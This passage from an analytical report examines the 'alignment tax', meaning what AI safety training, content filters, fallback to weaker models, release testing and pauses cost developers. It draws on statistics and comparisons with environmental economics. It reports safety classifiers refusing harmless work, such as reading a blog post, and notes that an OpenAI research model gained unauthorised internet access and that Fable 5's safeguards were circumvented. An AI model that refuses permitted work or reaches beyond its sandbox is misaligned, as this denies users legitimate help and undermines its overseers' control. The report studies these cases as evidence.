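| Yoon and colleagues | English safety examples | Positive in English, negative in four other languages | Judge preferred the safer model in 42% and about 58% | Moderate: equal amounts of data, perhaps unequal quality |

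Several of the gains have weak support. SafeChain reported an improvement that Huang and colleagues did not find in their tests, the smallest Qwen model gained but a larger model lost, and the refusal-free copies were an unreliable basis for comparison. But the clearest gain comes from the best-controlled experiment, and most of the losses come from experiments without a neutral version. Errors from weak designs could therefore favour either gains or losses, and there are too few well-designed experiments to show a pattern.

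OpenAI could settle part of the question with little extra work by testing its existing control model on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. If the control also beats the baseline by 5 to 7 points, the conversations produced the gain. If not, the rewards for beneficial behaviour probably produced it, and the case for a negative tax becomes much stronger.

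## What do safeguards and release checks cost?

Developers can also make an AI system safer without retraining the model. They can filter requests and answers, send risky requests to a weaker model, sell the full version only to vetted customers, test the model before release, or pause work on it. None of these measures changes the model's weights, so they can hardly make it more capable. Suppose a filter flags a share f of all tasks and hands them to a weaker model. The performance tax is then

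tax = f × (M − W),

where M is the main model's success rate on the flagged tasks and W is the weaker model's. If the filter flags 5 per cent of tasks, and the main model would solve 80 per cent of those and the weaker one 60 per cent, the tax is 1 point. If the system refuses the flagged tasks instead, W is zero and the tax is 4 points. The tax is negative only if the weaker model is better at the flagged tasks, and then a developer who cared only about performance would send them there anyway.

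The filters described here look for dangerous subjects, so they can't raise a model's scores the way a filter that caught wrong answers and made the model try again could. A negative tax would therefore have to come from customers' trust, access to a market the company could not otherwise enter, or incidents that the safeguard prevents.

### One model in two versions

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is a pair of models that Anthropic released in November 2026, Fable 5.2 for the general public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted customers. Like the 5.1 pair, they are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They differ only in their safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so differences in talent, data or computing power during training can't explain a gap between their scores.

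Fable's classifiers block most biology research, as well as high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 then answers the cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

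Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both new versions on only one benchmark. Anthropic's September announcement of the previous pair, *Made with Fable 5.1*, does the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Release | Benchmark | Fable | Mythos | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (September 2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 55.8 | 60.9 | 5.1 |
| 5.2 (November 2026) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6 | 75.3 | 0.7 |

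The November gap is too small to interpret. In September, Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model's score on the science test. If the errors were similar in November and independent of each other, the gap's standard error would be at least 5 points. At 5 points, the 95 per cent interval would run from a bonus of about 9 points to a tax of about 10. Comparing the versions task by task, as Miller recommends, would probably narrow the interval.

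The September gap is more informative, though part of it may also be chance. A blocked task can reduce Fable's successes by at most one, so if the gap is real, the safeguards intervened in at least 5.1 per cent of attempts. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the whole gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If that is right, the gap comes entirely from false positives, which are harmless requests that a filter flags by mistake. The smaller gap in November does not show that the tax fell, because the two tests are different.

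The measured tax also depends on how the developer scores a blocked task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On its other benchmarks, an Opus model completed the blocked tasks. A zero overstates the loss for customers who would normally get an answer from Opus. API customers must set up that fallback themselves, however, so a zero is realistic for those who have not.

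The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how much the tax varies with the kind of work. When Anthropic released them in June 2026, it reported that Fable 5 had passed a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But on an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench, a widely used programming benchmark, 20.9 per cent of attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. An average over all customers is therefore a poor guide to the tax on a programmer whose work resembles the benchmark.

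### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic's November table has no Fable scores for cybersecurity or protein design, where the two versions should differ most. In June, Anthropic did report that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The safeguard is meant to keep this capability from attackers, but losing it is a tax on users with legitimate needs, such as those defending a hospital's network.

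Vetting recovers some of the lost value, but organisations have to apply and wait. Anthropic also lets business customers use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their code for security flaws, and Pogorelec notes that they don't have to join the verification programme to do so. Restricting access can therefore lose less value when the company sells a safe use of the model separately.

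The gap measures only the effect of stricter safeguards over looser ones, because Mythos has safeguards too. Biologists who get access to Mythos 5.1, for example, still face all the safeguards outside their field. The gap doesn't measure the tax of safety training, since both versions had the same training.

Comparing sales or customer satisfaction would not be fair either, because the two versions have different customers. Mythos users work in security or biology, passed a vetting process and wanted the model enough to apply. If they were happier than Fable users, the difference might have nothing to do with the safeguards.

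Some drawbacks affect both versions. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect misuse, which is a problem for businesses with confidential data. It later worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Benchmark scores don't reflect the inconvenience to those customers or the engineering work.

### Are the safeguards becoming cheaper?

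Anthropic has reduced the number of interventions with each release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable 5.1 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent.

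If these figures are comparable, cybersecurity interventions have fallen to about 16 per cent of their original level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology interventions to about 9 per cent (0.15 × 0.6). The figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic measured some of them across several products and others in one.

Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, blocks fell by about 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 40 per cent for biology and 55 per cent overall. If nearly all blocks concerned these two fields, about three quarters of those in Fable 5.1 must have concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. The remaining tax therefore probably falls mainly on programmers.

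A filter may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because it forbids less. Anthropic reported 60 per cent fewer false positives after the September change, partly because it had begun to allow Fable to search for software vulnerabilities. A reduction in blocks is an innovation offset in Porter's sense only if the protection stays the same. Anthropic considers the safeguards in Fable 5.2 as robust as those in 5.1, so the November reduction is better evidence of an offset.

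Anthropic's figure of under 5 per cent of sessions counts justified blocks as well as mistakes, as the security news site The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It is therefore an upper limit on the disruption, not a measure of how often the filter was wrong. To estimate the rate of wrongful blocks, researchers would have to take a random sample of flagged requests and judge how many were harmless.

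Running the filter also takes computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which studied filters for a narrow set of weapons-related questions, reported that the filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used a check that needs little computing power on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious conversations. This system took one fortieth of the computing power of a classifier that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

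Those figures show that engineering can reduce this part of the tax, but we can't use them to work out what Fable's much broader filters cost to run. Anthropic's prices don't help either, because Fable and Mythos are priced the same. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, but that could be due to cheaper filters, a cheaper model or competition.

### What users think of refusals

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. SC World, a trade publication, quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that it rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These reports show that the safeguards blocked some harmless requests, but not how often, since people rarely post about requests that went through.

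Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) analyses nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals in which the model said it was technically unable to help. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive or when the refusal was detailed and tailored to the request.

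A company can therefore reduce the downside of a refusal without changing what it blocks. Anthropic's fallback to Opus has the same aim, since the company argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. But the votes in Pasch's study don't measure the effect of a fallback, and they may not represent customers who use one model for a long project.

Effective safeguards could lower a model's ranking, because ratings of this kind measure part of a safeguard's downside and almost none of its benefit. Someone who wants help with an attack will prefer the model that provides it, and the intended victim doesn't get to vote. Even voters who would be safer if the filter applied to everyone see only their own refusals.

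Users may also misjudge the cause of a problem. In July 2026, many users thought that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an independent benchmarking firm found that the model's weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users surveyed at that time would have reported a worse model, although the change was in the product around it.

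Safeguards can also reduce trust. Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters for cybersecurity and biology, as well as safeguards against helping other companies develop advanced AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the filters, which tell users when they intervene, but called the safeguards on AI development "the damaging part of the safety story". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic changed those safeguards to pass requests to an Opus model, as the filters did.

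### When a safeguard opens a market

The best argument for a negative tax is that without safeguards there might have been no product to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Fable, followed less than three months later. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone.

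The safeguards may well have a large negative tax compared with keeping the model restricted, but they have a positive tax compared with releasing the same model to everyone without them. Restriction is the right baseline only if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, which depends on its own policy. A rival with a looser policy could release a similar model without the safeguards and avoid that positive tax.

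A government can stop a developer from offering a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of the June launch, after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the United States imposed export controls. Both models were back by July 1, and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

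If the government would not have lifted the export controls without that classifier, the classifier was worth far more to Anthropic than it cost. But this gain existed only because of the controls, just as 3M's saving on pollution-control equipment existed only for a firm that had to comply. It doesn't show that Anthropic was better off than it would have been with neither the controls nor the classifier.

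### Testing and delay

Tests before release take time and expert labour. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had 32 people use it on difficult scientific tasks, 16 in each of two scenarios. Mowshowitz quotes participants on whether they could have finished within 16 hours without the model. If all 32 worked that long, the exercise took 512 hours, or about $100,000 at $200 an hour. Even after adding the cost of organising and grading it, the total is small for a leading AI company, so the delay to the release probably matters more.

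Testing can also improve the product, although it does not change the model by itself. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model responded less well than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this by changing the model's standing instructions on its website. Had it skipped the test, its customers would have been left to discover the problem. This avoided loss should count as a benefit of testing, but a capability benchmark would probably miss it.

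Companies can sometimes release a model sooner by using stricter filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. The broad filter therefore gave programmers access up to two months earlier. Biologists got little from the early release, but a delay would not have helped them either. The company's best choice depends on how much each group would have spent during those two months.

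A pause only delays work. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. In response, the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI now also requires a review before its staff can use a new research model, and another before release. A delay at the first review could slow the company's research as well as its sales, because staff would have to work with an older model for longer.

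To put a price on a pause like this, one would need to estimate

net cost = Dv + Tuc − rL.

Here T is the length of the pause in days, c is the daily cost of the affected computing power, and u is the share of that computing power left idle. D is the release delay in days, and v is the profit lost per day of delay. The last term is the benefit, where r is the reduction in the probability of a serious incident and L is the company's loss if one occurs.

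As an invented example, suppose an 11-day pause delays a release by 8 days, and each day of delay costs the company $5 million in profit. Its computing power is worth $10 million a day, and 30 per cent of it stands idle during the pause. The pause costs $40 million in lost profit and $33 million in idle computing, or $73 million in total. If an incident would cost the company $5 billion, the pause pays for itself when it reduces the probability of one by about 1.5 percentage points.

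OpenAI can tell how much of its computing power it switched to other work and whether the paused training determined the release date. If engineers were waiting for something else anyway, an 11-day pause might not delay the release. The lost profit is harder to estimate, because a later release mostly postpones sales. The company loses them for good only if customers go to a rival, or if the next model replaces this one on a fixed date.

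The reduction in risk is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe an incident that did not happen. Records of near misses would help, and so would evidence of how often similar failures got worse when a company carried on. It may also be right to compare a pause with a forced halt. Anthropic's loss of access in June lasted at most three weeks, but it stopped the sale of finished products, which is likely to cost more per day than a pause in research.

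L includes only what the company would lose, so a pause that prevented an attack on a power grid could be very good for society and still have a positive alignment tax.

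## Do AI companies that do more for safety perform better?

If safety helps a company win customers' trust, attract good recruits and avoid disasters, the gain should eventually appear in its revenue, staff and share price, though not in benchmark scores. Most of the public evidence so far is what the companies themselves say.

### Claims from executives and filings

On November 19, 2026, hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, said on stage at Nasdaq that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, also quotes a spokesperson who said Anthropic had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Both statements help the company with investors, customers and recruits. The spokesperson's claim is also weaker than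 the claim that safety carries a negative tax, because a careful company can succeed and still earn less than it would have by being careless.

Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity. There would be much less to balance if safety always raised profits. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares.

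Anthropic also told investors about a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over a risk they left out, so the warning doesn't show that other customers left. But any federal business that Anthropic lost is a cost of restricting how customers may use its models.

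In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety, which would make sense for a company trying to attract shareholders. He also lists several possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, including Fable's data retention, which Anthropic introduced to detect misuse.

Anthropic's position on pausing is more informative than its general statements about safety. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. A company that expected to benefit from pausing alone would not need its rivals to join. Anthropic therefore seems to expect a positive tax from pausing alone, at least for the long pauses at issue, if not for an 11-day pause like OpenAI's. The condition also suits Anthropic commercially,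 since a pause that bound everyone would protect its market position.

The evidence on whether safety helps companies attract and keep talent is mixed. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But staff who join a company for its principles may also leave when it disappoints them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Because the news covers resignations more than hires, a fair test would compare the share of job offers that candidates accept, and the share of staff who leave, at every company.

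### Do clean firms profit, or can profitable firms afford to be clean?

Economists have studied the same question in companies that choose to pollute less than the law requires.

*Beyond "Does it Pay to be Green?"* (Dixon-Fowler, Slater and colleagues, 2013) reports that most studies find greener firms do better financially. It lists several possible reasons, including less waste, a reputation that attracts customers and employees, and that good environmental performance reflects capable management. The last of these is a confound. If capable managers both cut pollution and raise profits, the two will go together even if cutting pollution earns the firm nothing.

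In *Does It Really Pay to Be Green?* (2001), Andrew King and Michael Lenox analyzed data on 652 American manufacturers from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted less had higher market valuations, but King and Lenox could not rule out that the firms' lasting characteristics and strategic position explained the link.

In *"It Pays to be Green": A Premature Conclusion?* (2006), Kjetil Telle similarly found that cleaner Norwegian plants did better economically, even after he allowed for characteristics such as size and industry. When he also controlled for lasting differences between plants, much as Greenstone and colleagues did with plant effects, the link was generally no longer statistically significant. A well-managed plant may be clean and profitable every year without being more profitable in its cleaner years. The result doesn't prove that cleanliness has no effect, because a plant whose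 pollution hardly changes provides little information about what a change would do.

Another approach is to see which comes first. Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber (2019), in *It is merely a matter of time*, combined 893 estimates from 142 studies and sorted them by the number of years between the two measurements. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures the link between two things while holding the study's other variables constant:

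r = t / √(t² + df).

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. A study with t = 2 and df = 396 gives a correlation of 2/20, or 0.1, the smallest that Hang and colleagues regard as economically significant.

| Years between measurements | Environmental performance first, financial performance later | Financial performance first, environmental performance later |
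|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.110 | −0.058 (not significant) |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.055 (not significant) |
| 5 | 0.117 | not given |

After one year, the stronger link runs from money to environmental performance. This fits what economists call the slack resources hypothesis, that a firm with spare money spends some of it on being green. The link from environmental performance to money reaches 0.1 only after two years. Hang and colleagues conclude that greener firms benefit in the long run, as the Porter hypothesis predicts.

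They also acknowledge that a correlation with later performance does not establish a cause. Good management can last for years, so it could make a firm clean today and profitable three years from now. A permanent advantage should produce a similar correlation at every interval, so the rise from 0.030 to 0.158 is some evidence that something else is involved. But the figures for different intervals may come from different studies, and the rise could reflect differences between those studies. The correlations are also small, and even the largest corresponds to only about 2.5 per cent of the variation that the studies' other variables left unexplained.

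A lack of correlation would also be hard to interpret. Hang and colleagues describe a theory by McWilliams and Siegel in which every firm spends on the environment until further spending stops being profitable. If the same is true of AI safety, a company that sells to hospitals might spend heavily on safety because its customers pay for it, while a company that sells a writing toy might spend very little. If both have chosen well, they could be equally profitable, and a comparison would show no benefit from safety even though the first company would lose money by cutting its safety spending.

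### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic is the obvious example of a company that emphasises safety and has done well. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November.

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so its founders evidently didn't wait for profits before investing in safety. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the slack resources hypothesis. But Anthropic can now afford far more safety work. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

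Over the year, Anthropic's models also became better at programming, the company obtained more computing power, and prices changed. Customers may have bought the models for any of these reasons. In describing the third quarter of 2026, when growth slowed to about 45 per cent from the previous quarter, Mowshowitz mostly discusses the product, saying that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

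People also disagree about whether Anthropic is the safer company. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he also has a professional interest in how people judge them.

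Anthropic's sales grew quickly after it weakened its safety commitments in February. The same figures that seem to show that safety helps a company commercially could therefore be used just as easily to argue that abandoning safety helps.

### Safety grades and capability rankings

Independent ratings don't rely on a company's description of itself. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine companies. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These three companies also have the strongest public models.

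The apparent correlation between safety and capability mostly reflects a difference between the three leaders and everyone else. The leaders also have more money, computing power and experienced staff than most of the others. If a company's resources have a correlation of 0.9 with its safety grade and 0.9 with its capability, then safety and capability will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if nothing else connects them.

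Nine companies are also too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96.

The order within the leading group is even weaker evidence. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, which matches the order of their safety scores. Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so the two orders would match by chance one time in six. In October, the same firm had called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1", although Google DeepMind was third for safety.

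Changes over time would be better evidence than a single ranking, for the same reason that Telle's comparisons within plants were better than comparisons between them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold while its safety score rose by 0.02, less than either rival's. This doesn't rule out a benefit from safety, since a reputation may take years to increase revenue. But if Anthropic's advantage comes from a culture it has had since its founding, changes over time can't reveal it, because there is no earlier period without that culture to compare against.

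Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports larger changes elsewhere, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. A researcher could check whether Meta's models then improved relative to xAI's, but that would still compare only two companies.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of safety. Ten of the 37 indicators in the 2026 index concern information sharing, and a company can publish excellent documents about a dangerous model. Fortune (2025) reports that the reviewers for the December 2025 edition relied on public material and on survey responses from five of the eight companies. A rich company can more easily pay people to write policies and answer surveys, so money may raise the grade without making the models safer.

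A single grade can also hide disagreements about what should count towards it. Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the reviewers placed Anthropic first but criticised its "questionable military engagements". A reviewer who gave more weight to military use might have ranked the companies differently.

### Three methods and too few companies

Economists have methods for separating the effect of one decision from everything else that happens to a company. An event study looks at the share price when the company announces the decision. Researchers first estimate how the shares normally move with the market, usually from months of earlier prices. They then calculate

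abnormal return = R − (a + bM),

where R is the return on the company's shares that day, M is the return on the market, and a and b describe their usual relationship. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market falls by 1 per cent, the shares should fall by 1.5 per cent. If they rise by 1 per cent instead, the abnormal return is 2.5 per cent.

AI developers have short share-price histories. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and SpaceX, which has an AI division, in June. Google and Meta have traded for much longer, but most of their value comes from other businesses. Before Anthropic listed, Mowshowitz used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate that its value had fallen by about 4 per cent in response to its third-quarter results. Such markets could substitute for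 share prices, although a few traders may be able to move their prices.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This is not an abnormal return in the above sense, because the company and its banks chose the offer price and there were no earlier trades from which to estimate a and b. The company's market value then fell from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion by November 28. Movements of this size would hide the effect of most safety measures. If unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 4 per cent, an announcement has to move the price by about 8 per cent to stand out, or about $80 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Even then, an event study would measure only investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

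Difference-in-differences uses results such as revenue instead of expectations. It compares the change at a company that adopted a measure with the change at companies that did not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

The method assumes that the adopter and its rival would have changed equally without the measure. For companies that grow quickly, the result can depend on whether change is measured in dollars or percentages. Suppose the adopter's revenue rises from $10 billion to $18 billion, while a larger rival's rises from $20 billion to $34 billion. The adopter gained $6 billion less than its rival, which suggests that the measure hurt it, but grew 10 percentage points faster (80 per cent against 70), which suggests that the measure helped. A researcher has to choose between dollars and percentages in advance and defend the choice with data from before the adoption.

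A synthetic control is a weighted average of other companies, such as 60 per cent of one rival and 40 per cent of another, chosen so that its past resembles the adopter's. The estimated effect is the difference between the adopter and this average after the adoption. The method works badly for an unusual company. If the rivals' revenues doubled, tripled and quadrupled in the year before the adoption, no weighted average of them can match a company whose revenue grew twelvefold.

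AI companies also affect one another. If a safety measure persuades customers worth $1 billion to switch from a rival, the company that adopted it gains $1 billion and the rival loses $1 billion, so a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect would be $2 billion. Imitation makes the estimate too small instead. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If its rivals copy a profitable measure, they gain from it too, and a comparison between the companies may show no effect.

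The small number of companies limits all of these comparisons. Researchers often check a result with a permutation test. They pretend that a different company adopted the measure, recalculate the effect, and repeat this for every possible choice. The p-value is the share of choices, including the real one, that give an effect at least as large as the actual effect.

With eight companies and one adopter, there are only eight choices. Even if the adopter did better than all the others, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/8, or 0.125, so the result can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. That would take at least 20 companies. With four adopters, the number of choices is

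8! / (4! × 4!) = 70,

and the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. It doubles to 2/70 if the test also counts equally large losses. Collecting monthly figures instead of yearly ones doesn't help, because there are still only eight companies.

Even a p-value of 1/70 would be misleading if the companies chose whether to adopt the measure, because the test treats every group of four as equally likely to be the adopters. If the four richest companies adopted the measure because they could afford it, a low p-value would show only that those four did better than the rest.

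### Better sources of variation

Companies that intend to adopt the same measure anyway could start at different times. If eight companies adopted it one by one in random order, there would be 40,320 possible orders, compared with only eight ways to pick a single company. An outside evaluator with too few staff to start everywhere at once could arrange this at little extra cost. The gaps would have to be long, because Hang and colleagues' results suggest that the financial benefits of voluntary measures may take about two years to appear. With three-month gaps, the last company would start only 21 months after the first.

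A single company can run a much larger experiment on its customers. It could randomly assign them to one of two filters that it considers equally safe, or give a random subset of them a detailed account of its safety testing. It would then compare how many in each group renew their contracts. If about 80 per cent normally renew, it would need roughly 25,000 customers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point. It should assign whole organisations, so that colleagues don't compare different versions. The company could also test the claim about talent by mentioning its safety work in a random half of its job advertisements. Neither experiment would measure the value of the company's overall reputation, because people in both groups already know it.

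Government purchasing rules could provide evidence about reputation and certification. Suppose a government requires an independent safety audit for AI contracts above $1 million. Researchers could compare how often audited companies win contracts just above and just below that limit. This would let them study many contracts instead of eight companies. They would have to check that officials weren't splitting purchases to avoid the rule. Any gain would also depend on the rule, as 3M's saving on pollution-control equipment did.

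The order to stop using Anthropic's technology is a cruder experiment of the same kind. To estimate how much federal business the company lost by refusing the government's terms, researchers with access to sales records could compare the change in its federal sales with the change in its private sales, and make the same comparison for its rivals. The estimate would be wrong if the refusal also attracted or repelled private customers, because private sales would no longer indicate how federal sales would have changed without the dispute.

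## What should a developer publish before the claim is believed?

A developer who claims a negative alignment tax may mean that one model scored well after safety training, or that any company would profit from doing the same. These claims need very different evidence, and developers rarely say which one they are making. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that AI companies are "not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. As a result, Cotra writes, people are planning audits before companies have made definite claims to audit.

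The five grades below would make claims about the alignment tax more definite. They are this reference's own proposal, not an established standard.

### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | Evidence | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal | A success story, a comparison with the raw pretrained model, or any before-and-after test without a neutral version | "Our model was better after this training than before it." |
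| Matched | Two versions of one model that differ only in the safety measure, with an interval for the difference | "On this model, the measure added 2 points compared with the same amount of neutral training." |
| General | Matched comparisons on several model families and sizes, with a margin fixed in advance | "On models like these, the measure adds more than 1 point." |
| Replicated | The same result from people with no stake in it | "The gain does not depend on our methods or our staff." |
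| Adopted | Lasting use by developers with no safety motive | "Companies that care only about performance use this measure because it pays." |

Each grade also requires everything in the rows above it except the anecdote. A claim that a measure has no alignment tax can earn the same grades if the developer tests for equivalence instead of a gain. For a claim about a product or a company, the developer can use randomly assigned customers instead of matched models.

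Evidence from adoption needs the most care. The popularity of RLHF, for example, is weak evidence about harmlessness training, because a company can use RLHF without it. Adoption supports the claim only for a part of the method that developers could drop and have chosen to keep, and only where no law or customer requires it. It should also last for several generations of models, because companies also copy one another's mistakes.

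### What to disclose

The grade depends on facts that only the developer may know, so the developer should publish:

- *The baseline and the reason for choosing it.* If the developer tried several baselines, it should give the result for each.
- *The full cost.* This includes staff time, payments for data, computing power and days of delay, as well as any lost performance.
- *Every benchmark it ran,* including those on which the score fell.
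- *Every safety measure it tried and abandoned,* with the results.
- *The safety gain,* measured on the same versions as the tax.
- *Financial interests.* Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among its requirements that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A researcher who owns shares in the company that sells the model cannot meet that condition, but can disclose the shares.

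Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety behaviour separately. A single combined score could hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. They also recommend fixing in advance how many attempts an attacker gets. A model that resists one attempt may fail on the hundredth. Ren and colleagues ask designers of safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with general capability, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability.

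### How selective reporting creates a gain

Suppose a safety measure has no effect on capability, many teams test it, and each team's result has a standard error of 2 points. If the teams publish only statistically significant gains, every published gain is at least 3.9 points and the average is about 4.7. This can happen without any team lying, because the teams that didn't publish may have decided that a null result wasn't worth writing up.

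A single developer can make the same mistake. If it tries ten measures that have no real effect, each with a standard error of 1 point, the best of the ten will appear to add about 1.5 points on average. A reader who knows about the other nine can discount the result. The developer can also retest the winner with new training runs and new questions, where its expected gain is zero.

When there are many studies of the same measure, a funnel plot can reveal that some are missing. It places each study's result on one axis and its standard error on the other. Precise studies should lie close to the true effect and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, which gives the shape of a funnel. If teams have withheld their losses, one side of the funnel is empty. In the example above, the average published gain would be 1.2 points for studies with a standard error of 0.5, 2.3 points for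 those with a standard error of 1, and 4.7 for those with a standard error of 2. Researchers can fit a line to such results,

published gain = a + b × standard error,

where a estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Here b is about 2.3 and a is zero, the true effect.

A funnel plot needs at least ten or so studies, and it can mislead in AI research. Teams with small budgets may run small tests on small models. Anthropic's early RLHF training helped large models and harmed small ones, so a lopsided funnel might reflect model size rather than missing studies.

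A specification curve looks for selective reporting within one study. The researcher lists every reasonable way to analyse the data, carries out all of them, and sorts the results. Take the earlier example of a model that got 700 of 1,000 harmless questions right, and after safety training declined 100 and got 640 right. Four reasonable scoring rules give these changes, in points per 100 questions:

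| Scoring rule | Change |
|---|---|
| A refusal counts the same as a wrong answer | −6.0 |
| A wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good | −2.0 |
| Refusals don't count at all | +1.1 |
| A wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good | +2.0 |
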